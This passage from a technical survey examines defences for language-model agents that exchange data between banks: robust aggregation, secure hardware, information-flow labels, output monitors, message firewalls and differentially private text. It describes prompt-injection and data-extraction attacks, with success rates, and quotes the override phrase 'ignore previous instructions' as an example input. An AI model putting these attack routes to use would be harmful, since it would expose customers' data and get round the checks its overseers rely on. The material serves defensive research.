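| 8 | 6.5 and 6.8 | 13.3 |

Krum selects 1.0, while the average, 2.52, is larger than any of the four ordinary updates. Attackers can evade such rules by making a harmful update resemble the honest ones. *ByzFL* (2025) points out that honest updates can also lie far apart when clients have very different data. Developers therefore sometimes reduce this variation before applying the rule.

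According to *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026), it is unclear whether outlier rejection is compatible with existing secure aggregation methods. Partial solutions exist for numerical data. For example, *FORTA* (2025) applies a modified Krum to noisy stand-ins for the updates, so the server can choose clients without seeing what each one sent.

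*PVBRF-ID* (2026), a design for detecting intrusions in oilfield networks, has each site prove that its hidden update is no longer than a limit B. If f malicious sites are among the m sites that pass, they can shift the average by at most

f × B / m

If one of ten sites is malicious and the limit is 2, the shift is at most 0.2, so the server can reduce the damage without identifying the attacker.

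### No equivalent distance for text

A limit on length or distance does not work the same way for text as for numerical updates, because a short sentence can do great harm. The instructions "send applications with expired documents to a reviewer" and "approve applications with expired documents without a reviewer" share most of their words and their topic, so their embeddings may be close together, but the second would be disastrous for a bank. *When Latent Agents Lie* uses the older rules only as baselines, because their guarantees concern numerical updates.

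One way around this is to have agents score texts and then combine the scores. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) presents DecentLLMs, a system in which several agents write answers and others grade them. The system combines the grades with a geometric median, a kind of average that resists extreme values as long as most graders are honest.

In *Byzantine-Robust Federated RAG via Aligned Calibration and Fixed-Membership Conformal Prediction* (2026), participants also report numerical scores for possible answers. The method produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, whatever the malicious participants report, as long as their number stays within a limit fixed in advance. A plain average of the scores missed this target when injected instructions took over some of the models.

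Scoring restores some protection against malicious participants, but the graders must read the text they score. It works better for questions with a right answer than for business advice, where two honest banks could disagree about, for example, whether a rule is too strict.

### Running the reader in secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer whose memory the operator and other software cannot read. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) proposed that a capable model in a restricted environment could act as a trusted third party for people who don't trust each other. The banks could send encrypted records to the protected area, where only the model would read them.

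Before sending anything, each bank can check what is running there through remote attestation:

1. The bank sends a fresh random number.
2. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it together with the random number, using a key that the operator cannot access.
3. The bank checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the program it agreed to.

Omega, the system in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), extends such checks to the agent's code, its models and the user's input.

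Duddu and He (2026) tested a reader of this kind in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*. In one of their examples, which is close to the banks' situation, two parties each hold a secret list of suspicious accounts and want to learn only which types of fraud both lists contain. The experiments used public texts instead of bank records and covered three tasks: answering questions about a private document, finding categories common to several private sets, and searching a private database.

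The hardware alone did not protect the private details, because the model could reveal them in its answers. Queries designed to extract them succeeded 49% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and task. Duddu and He then added two defences. They trained the model to withhold private details even when its internal activity was pushed towards revealing them, and had a second model check each answer and rewrite it if necessary. With both defences, average leakage was at most 5% in every test, including those with indirect requests to describe or spell out a secret.

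The true leakage may be higher than measured. The automatic detector that labelled private details looked only for names, places, dates, email addresses and telephone numbers, so it would miss a trade secret. Qwen3-8B served as both the checker and the judge of whether the final answer leaked, so both could miss the same paraphrase.

Answering a question about a document took two to three seconds without a check, about 11 seconds with one, and about 40 seconds if the answer needed rewriting. Processing several parties' requests together reduced the time per request. Purely cryptographic methods are much slower, and Duddu and He cite one that takes about five minutes per token on a model with seven billion parameters.

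In principle, a protected reader could also check contributions while keeping them hidden from the operator. It could read each bank's skill file, reject the harmful ones and release only the merged library. Duddu and He measured how well their reader kept secrets, but not whether it could detect a malicious contribution.

### Releasing only totals

Google already uses a reader in secure hardware for a narrower purpose. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, describe how it finds out which topics people record in its Recorder app:

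1. The user's device encrypts a transcript and attaches a policy that lists the programs allowed to process it.
2. A key service, which also runs in secure hardware, gives the decryption key only to those programs.
3. A small Gemma model reads each transcript separately and assigns it a topic. The software resets the model after each one.
4. Another program counts the topics, adds noise for differential privacy and releases only the totals.

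The privacy guarantee in Google's design does not depend on the model working correctly. A planted instruction could make the model misclassify the transcript that contains it, but the model never processes another user's transcript at the same time. Clio, another system, asks a language model to remove private information from summaries. *Urania* (2025) explains that Clio's protection is hard to state formally because it depends on how well the model does this.

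The three banks could use this method to sort their failed applications by cause and publish noisy counts, but not to share written advice, because only numbers leave the protected area.

### Which objections the hardware answers

*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) surveys what secure hardware can and cannot do for agents. The table applies that analysis to a central party that reads the banks' messages.

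| Objection | Does secure hardware answer it? |
|---|---|
| The operator could read the banks' data | Mostly, but timing and memory use can still give information away |
| The operator could secretly replace the model | Yes, if the banks check the attestation |
| An injected instruction could mislead the reader | No |
| A bank could send false information | No, because attestation identifies software and does not check whether a statement is true |
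| The model could contain a backdoor from its training | No, because a compromised model passes the same check |
| A recipient could misuse data after release | No |
| The operator could switch the reader off | No |

Attestation could make a central reader easier for rivals and regulators to accept. No bank has to take the operator's word for what the program does, and Duddu and He's design lets a regulator verify which model and rules produced an answer. However, the banks must trust the chip's manufacturer. *VET Your Agent* (2025) warns that attackers can extract the keys from such hardware, and an attacker with the signing key could forge an attestation. Google's system also assumes that the manufacturer and the operator do not collude.

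Secure hardware also restricts the choice of model. The banks need a model they can run themselves, so they cannot use models that companies offer only through their own servers. Duddu and He used models with seven to nine billion parameters so that the reader and its checker would fit on one graphics processor. Larger models can run on newer or additional processors, but this costs more. The choice matters because, in Shi and colleagues' experiment, replacing the filter's model with a weaker one removed almost half of the protection.

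## Tests of defences that need no central reader

Each bank can also run its own defences without showing its messages to a common reader. In several tests, such defences cut the share of attacks that succeeded from more than half to a few percent. They work best against injected instructions and against data sent to the wrong recipient. None of them has been shown to stop someone from combining harmless answers from several banks.

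| Defence | Over-disclosure | Combination across parties | Injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-flow control | Keeps data from unauthorised readers, but not from authorised ones who don't need it | No | Keeps planted text from triggering important actions |
| Typed messages and less detailed data | Mostly | No, though fewer details are available to combine | Yes, on channels that use them |
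| Monitoring during generation | Passwords and keys only | No | Theft of passwords and keys only |
| Differentially private text | Tagged words only | Only if all releases share one budget | Can limit the influence of one source |
| Signatures | No | No | Forged messages only |

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and enforces, outside the model, where labelled data may go. In *APPA* (2026), a label is a pair (R, t), where R is the set of parties who may read the data and t is its level of trust. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the label

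(R, t) ∧ (R′, t′) = (R ∩ R′, min(t, t′))

When two labelled pieces of data are combined, only parties who may read both may read the result, and the result is only as trustworthy as the less trusted piece. Software usually cannot tell which parts of the context a language model used, so the model's output gets the combined label of the whole context.

Labels could have stopped the theft described earlier, in which a planted sentence made bank A's agent email bank B's answer to Kestrel Shipping.

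| Step | Label of the new data | Label of the agent's context |
|---|---|---|
| A bank officer asks the agent to process the application | A, B, C and Kestrel; trusted | A, B, C and Kestrel; trusted |
| The agent reads Kestrel's document | A, B, C and Kestrel; untrusted | A, B, C and Kestrel; untrusted |
| Bank B answers that the owner missed two payments | A and B; trusted | A and B; untrusted |
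| The agent tries to email Kestrel | A and B; untrusted | The software blocks the call |

The software blocks the email because Kestrel is not among the permitted readers. It would also block a paraphrase of bank B's answer, since the new wording gets the same label. It doesn't need to recognise the planted sentence as an attack.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes FIDES, an agent that applies two rules before tool calls. The agent may take an important action only if its context is trusted, and it may send a message only to people who are allowed to read everything in it. The first rule is very restrictive on its own, because an agent that has read one applicant's document could no longer take any important action.

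FIDES therefore stores untrusted data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to a tool or to a second model that has no tools. In the full design, it can also ask the second model a yes-or-no question, such as whether a certificate is missing. A yes or no is too short to contain a planted instruction, so a policy can let the planner act on the answer.

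Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacker goals in four simulated workplaces. With GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES without its policy checks. With the checks, the benchmark recorded three successes, but they inspected these and concluded that none was real.

The next table shows the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack.

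| Workplace | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES completed about half of the banking tasks, while the unprotected agent completed nearly all of them. Many of these tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. With a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, the average advantage of FIDES over the ordinary agent with checks rose from 8 to 16 percentage points.

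The labels in this test were unusually good because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels missed no attack. A bank would not know in advance which fields attackers would use. It could distrust everything from outside, but its agent would then complete fewer tasks. The tested version left out the restricted yes-or-no answers, so their value remains unmeasured.

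FIDES assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) reports that earlier agents of this kind also trust the tools' code. These agents would therefore not block the helper tools that Li and colleagues used to harvest data if the bank already trusted the tools' provider to read that data.

The calls an agent makes can also reveal information to outsiders. If bank A asks bank C for an extra check only when bank B reports missed payments, bank C may infer the missed payments from the request alone. FIDES does not prevent this, because Costa and colleagues consider a complete ban too restrictive. *SPA* (2026) extends the labels to any action that depends on secret or untrusted data.

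In May 2026, these methods were still largely confined to research. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found eight academic papers with a working design for labelling trust or data, but no production system that had one.

### Requests disguised as ordinary work

An outsider can obtain private data without injecting instructions. Suppose bank C's agent sends bank B's agent a list of ten loan defaults, some invented, and asks it to delete the wrong ones. Bank B's agent writes nothing secret, but bank C learns from the remaining entries which defaults are real.

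Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, tested this attack and two others. One asks the agent to fill in its part of a shared document. The other makes the request by email and has the agent write the answer on a shared page. Their defence, FlowSeal, works as follows:

1. The owner registers sensitive records and lists who may receive each one.
2. Code outside the model tracks which of these records the agent has read.
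3. The same code intercepts every attempt to write or send something and checks the recipient.
4. If the owner has neither approved nor banned the recipient, a separate model compares the records with the proposed output. It answers only "SAFE" or "BLOCKED", and never sees the conversation.

The researchers ran each of 105 scenarios three times on DeepSeek-V3.2. The baseline in the table is an agent whose prompt describes a strict procedure for obtaining consent.

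| Attack | Items leaked with the consent prompt | Items leaked with FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in a shared document | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Delete the wrong entries | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Ask on one channel, answer on another | 43.8% | 2.2% |

Agents with FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, close to the 75.9% completed with the best alternative. They did much worse when the recipient was entitled to the data. In runs where the owner would consent if asked, the agents delivered 32.7% of the requested records, compared with 61% to 86% under the other defences, partly because they asked for consent less often. That would be a serious drawback for banks, which have to exchange some customer data.

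Shim and colleagues prove that a protected record can reach an unauthorised recipient only if the separate model wrongly answers "SAFE". When they made that model approve everything, leakage in the shared-document attack rose to 24.9%. When they made it block everything, leakage was 1.3%, but the agents completed no harmless tasks.

The separate model is harder to mislead than the agent because it receives only the records and the proposed output. But an attacker may be able to get the agent to copy a planted sentence into that output. Shim and colleagues leave prompt injection out of their threat model, so FlowSeal's results concern over-disclosure. They argue that FIDES would fail against their attacks because its model enforces the policies, but they did not test FIDES. Costa and colleagues instead describe its policy checks as running in ordinary code.

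*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses only injection. A second model audits each tool call without seeing the raw documents that might contain planted text. It checks whether the tool suits the agent's role, whether the call serves the user's request, and whether details such as the recipient match that request. If a call fails a check, the agent receives an explanation and can revise the call once.

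AgentVisor reduced the average attack success rate to 0.65% and lowered task success by 1.45%. The attacks that came through documents and other outside content were mostly weak even without a defence. Six of the seven types succeeded less than 4% of the time, and the seventh succeeded 45% of the time. Another weakness is that a revised call runs without a second audit.

### When labelled data leaves the bank

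Bank B can attach the label "A and B only" to its answer, but its own software stops enforcing the label once the answer reaches bank A. Bank A's agent might ignore the label, or an employee might paste the text into a program that doesn't use labels.

Existing designs mostly deal with this problem inside one owner's systems. *Flowsh* (2026) stores labels with files so that the labels survive from one session to the next. Other programs on the computer can change these labels, and the design assumes the user's machine can be trusted. Bank B has no comparable reason to trust a machine at bank A. *APPA* can work with tools that supply no labels, but a trusted component has to fill in the missing label before a sensitive call.

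According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), restrictions on data must remain enforceable across tasks, interfaces and agents. One system in this survey, multi-CaMeL, sends trusted instructions and data from tools through separate channels, so the receiving planner does not read the data as instructions. This could reduce injection between banks, but only if the receiving bank also runs multi-CaMeL.

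Bank B should therefore treat each message as a final release to everyone at bank A who might see it. A contract can forbid misuse, and remote attestation can show which program receives the answer, but neither stops an employee from copying it. Bank A should assign its own labels to whatever it receives, because a compromised partner could mark a malicious message as trusted.

### Replacing free text with fields

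The banks could also agree not to exchange free text. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, convert each incoming message into fixed fields before the user's agent reads it:

1. A language model extracts values for fields on an agreed list, such as price or date.
2. Ordinary code removes any field that is not on the list and any value that has the wrong type or lies outside the permitted range.
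3. The code replaces names with neutral identifiers. If an attacker names a hotel "ignore previous instructions", the agent sees only "hotel_3".

A planted instruction may mislead the model in the first step, but the code still rejects anything that does not fit the format.

Suppose a reply to an identity check may contain only a status with four possible values, a risk band with four, and the month of the last check. There are 4 × 4 × 12 = 192 possible replies, so each carries less than 8 bits. Bank B's agent could not mention two missed payments in such a reply, and an attacker could not use one to ask for a customer's full file. Two colluding agents could still encode a secret across many replies.

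A second firewall makes the user's data less precise before the agent receives it. For travel planning, it turns a home address into a region and an exact age into "adult". It does not receive the other agent's messages, so that agent cannot persuade it to release more detail. A language model derives the rules for both firewalls from sample conversations in the same domain.

Abdelnabi and colleagues tested the firewalls against 864 attacks in travel, real estate and insurance. The table shows how often attacks on GPT-5 succeeded in the travel tasks.

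| Attacker's aim | No firewall | Less detailed data only | Fixed fields only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain private data | 88.5% | 29.3% | 20.7% | 7.8% |
| Manipulate the agent | 55.3% | 30.8% | 1.1% | 3.3% |

Fixed fields provided most of the protection against manipulation, and the difference between 1.1% and 3.3% could be chance. Across all three domains, the success rate of attacks on GPT-5's private data fell from 84.7% to 10.2%. Claude Sonnet 4 still leaked data in 16.8% of such attacks.

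Reducing the detail in the data worked better than an all-or-nothing filter. In a smaller comparison on GPT-5, 67.3% of privacy attacks succeeded against the researchers' version of AirGap, which either passes a piece of data unchanged or blocks it. With the two firewalls, 5.5% succeeded. The AirGap filter failed most often on data that the task needed in some form.

The firewalls reduced usefulness only slightly, if at all, in the travel tasks. With both in place, GPT-5's plans covered 95.6% of the required items, down from 96.6%. Coverage fell from 90.5% to 86.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro but rose from 83.1% to 96.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, perhaps because Flash had fewer distractions.

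This method suits travel because prices, dates and room types fit easily into fields, but the formats for the three domains still needed between 112 and 217 fields. If bank C discovers a new kind of fraud, its warning may not fit any existing field. Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended work would need more text fields, which weakens the protection.

Shim and colleagues report that agents completed only 25.1% of harmless tasks with a firewall of this kind. Their version judged outgoing messages instead of converting incoming ones, and it left out the firewall that makes data less precise, so it is not a fair test of fixed fields.

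Most of the remaining privacy failures disclosed too much detail, such as naming the traveller's sports when "high-risk adventure activities" would have been enough. About three-quarters of the remaining manipulation consisted of valid offers that the user did not need. A sender can also put false information in a valid field, so bank C could report "identity confirmed" for someone it had never checked. Abdelnabi and colleagues assume that the user's own data is free of planted text, so protecting against a poisoned document from an applicant would require another defence.

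### Catching secrets as the model writes

A monitor can also stop a model partway through writing a secret. *PRISM* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) relies on the model usually becoming very certain of the next token when it copies a password. Entropy measures the model's uncertainty. It is 2 bits when four tokens are equally likely, but about 0.24 bits when one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each.

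PRISM gives each token a risk score based on entropy and other signals, such as whether the text looks like an access key. It lets low-risk tokens through, masks medium-risk ones and stops the output when the risk is high. A final check compares the output with hashed fragments of registered secrets. Each agent has its own monitor, so a bank could use PRISM without its partners' cooperation.

A test of PRISM used 2,000 tasks and four agents that ran on small open models and shared one context. The agents leaked a secret in 71.2% of tasks without a defence, in none with PRISM, and in 15.0% with the next-best defence.

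Two other figures in the paper are confusing. It gives PRISM a recall of 0.712, but seems to have counted all 2,000 tasks as leaks when calculating it. The same figure is the share of tasks that leaked without a defence, and recall equals the fall in the leak rate for nearly all the other defences too. The recall therefore probably doesn't mean that the monitor missed 29% of the leaks, as it normally would. The paper also gives a utility of 0.893, defined as the share of tasks with unchanged output. This cannot be right if PRISM stopped leaks in 71.2% of tasks, because it must have changed the output in those tasks.

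PRISM looks for credentials such as passwords and access keys, so it would probably let through a sentence about missed loan payments. The main version also needs the model's token probabilities, which a bank may not have if it rents a closed model. Without them, secrets leaked in 1.4% of tasks. Tapwal and colleagues leave encoded and fragmented secrets to future work.

### Randomness in the choice of words

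Most text updates have no finite ε, as explained earlier, but a model can write text with a differential privacy guarantee if it chooses its words at random within set limits. Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *DP-Fusion*, do this when a model paraphrases a document. A tagger first marks the sensitive tokens. For each new token, the model then calculates one set of probabilities with the marked tokens visible and one with them hidden. The software mixes the two:

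p = λ · p(visible) + (1 − λ) · p(hidden)

It uses the largest λ that keeps the mixture close enough to the hidden version, and draws the next token from the result.

Suppose the model is about to write "two missed payments" or "some missed payments". With the customer's details hidden, "two" has a probability of 10% and "some" has 90%. With the details visible, the probabilities are reversed. If λ is 0.1, the probability of "two" in the mixture is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 10% = 18%. A reader who sees "two" therefore learns little about this customer.

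Thareja and colleagues measure the distance between the mixture and the hidden version with the Rényi divergence of order 2. Here it is

ln(0.18² / 0.10 + 0.82² / 0.90) ≈ 0.07

The researchers tested limits from 0.01 to 0.10, so this λ would satisfy the loosest one.

The guarantee covers a group of tagged tokens, such as all the names in a document. It does not cover everything about a customer, and it does not cover words the tagger missed. On the court documents in the test, an off-the-shelf tagger missed 3.9% of the sensitive items.

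Every token that the model writes uses up some of the guarantee. With a single group of tagged tokens, a limit of 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the formula in the paper reduces to

ε = 0.02 × (number of tokens written) + 6.9

A 100-token insight has an ε of 8.9. If bank A writes ten such insights from the same record, the total is 1,000 tokens and ε reaches 26.9. The bank would have to stop using that record once ε reached an agreed maximum.

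In the experiments, ε ranged from about 16 to 66, which offers little formal protection because even an ε of 16 allows the probability of an output to grow almost nine-million-fold. The practical evidence comes from an attack in which the attacker chose the missing details from five candidates, so random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The last column shows perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the original document, so lower is better.

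| Method | Attacker's success | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the full document | 62.7% | 1.03 |
| Remove sensitive words, then paraphrase | 27.7% | 1.46 |
| DP-Fusion, strictest limit | 26.0% | 1.459 |
| DP-Fusion, loosest limit | 29.3% | 1.426 |

DP-Fusion was barely better than removing the tagged words. Thareja and colleagues expect a larger advantage in documents with more sensitive content, where removal deletes more of the text.

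The same method can limit prompt injection by treating each retrieved passage as a group. An injection that succeeded at least 90% of the time against undefended models never succeeded at the three reported settings. The limit applies to harmless passages too, so a strict setting could make the agent neglect information it needs.

*InferDPT* (2023) protects a prompt from the company that runs the model. It replaces each token with a randomly chosen one of similar meaning, so "Marchenko missed two payments" might become "Kovalenko skipped three invoices". The remote model works on the altered text, and a smaller local model then uses its output and the original document to write a usable answer.

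InferDPT's privacy guarantee applies to the altered text that leaves the bank. The final answer can contain any detail from the original text, so a bank that shared that answer with its partners would need another defence. Stronger noise also makes the remote model's output less useful. *No Free Lunch Theorem for Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference* (2024) examines this tradeoff.

### Signatures and the IETF draft

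Signing messages would stop an outsider from posing as bank B or altering its messages, but an agent that has obeyed a planted instruction would still sign its harmful messages. Similarly, a signature on a skill file identifies the author but doesn't show that the skill is safe or free of customer data.

*Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Architecture for Multi-Tenant Agent Systems* (Kale, 2026) uses signatures in a broader plan for organisations whose agents learn together. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, not an adopted standard. It leaves communication to existing protocols such as MCP and A2A and adds privacy rules for the learning. Signed records of each round can help a bank check whether the coordinator combined the updates correctly, but Kale notes that they do not limit what the result reveals.

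The draft requires someone to track the total privacy loss over all rounds. Its example has 250 organisations, of which 25 take part in each of 100 rounds, and protects each organisation's whole contribution. The more noise they add, the lower the total ε:

| Noise, as a multiple of the clipping limit | Total ε after 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 7.5 |
| 1.5 | 4.4 |
| 2.0 | 2.9 |

If the agreed budget is 3, only the last setting allows all 100 rounds. Training must stop when the budget runs out unless the task gets a new authorisation. Because the example protects whole organisations, its guarantee would also cover business rules that a bank applies in every case. However, the guarantee depends on having many participants, and three banks would be far fewer than the example's minimum of 25 per round.

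Kale also describes how a dishonest coordinator could get around secure aggregation by grouping one honest bank with 24 accomplices and subtracting their known updates from the total. The draft recommends selecting groups in a way participants can verify and having each participant add some of the noise.

The draft lists gradients, model parameters, statistics and adapter weights as update types. It has no method for clipping or adding noise to a written insight or a skill file, and its privacy budget does not count live messages or tool calls. Three banks could therefore follow all its rules for learning and still reveal a customer's missed payments over A2A.

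Kale's draft warns that text injected into one organisation's records can influence the shared model. It recommends recording where training examples came from, rejecting unsuitable sources, and not letting the model being trained decide what is safe to expose. FederatedSkill relies on a similar judgement, since the model that performed a task also decides what to leave out of the patch. Kale's draft is a specification and contains no experiments.

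### When every local check passes

In the earlier salary example, labels would have allowed both the amount and the name, because the asker was permitted to receive each. The asker then combined them outside either agent's control.

Less detailed data can also identify someone when combined. Suppose a bank has 10,000 business customers. One in 20 is in a certain region, one in 50 is in shipping, and one in 10 has a foreign director. If these traits are independent, only one customer is likely to have all three:

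10,000 × 1/20 × 1/50 × 1/10 = 1

Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Their firewalls do not calculate what several fields reveal together, and they protect only the channel between two agents. Shim and colleagues also note that an attacker could split one fact across several messages that each pass FlowSeal's check, but they did not test this attack.

A bank can keep a history of its own disclosures. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes GAAP, a system that keeps such a history across tasks. This could help if someone asked the same bank both questions on different days, but not if they asked each question at a different bank.

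The banks could instead share a limit on the risk of disclosure. Each would estimate how much its answer raised that risk, and secure aggregation would reveal only the total. But the combined risk of several answers can exceed the sum of their separate risks. In the salary example, each answer might raise the risk by 0.05 on its own, for a total of 0.10, while the two together raise it to 0.90. With a limit of 0.5, the banks would approve both answers.

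Xu and colleagues' ledger avoids this error because its monitor tracks both disclosures, but this makes the monitor a central reader. Differential privacy also avoids it, since the sum of the ε values limits what all the releases reveal together, but exact answers such as a name or a salary have no finite ε.

Patil and colleagues' collaborative defence comes closest to a tested solution. It blocked most attempts to combine answers, but it would require the banks to show each other confidential exchanges. Cryptography could in principle let the banks judge the combined risk without revealing those exchanges, but none of these studies tried it, and it would be very slow if a language model had to make the judgement.
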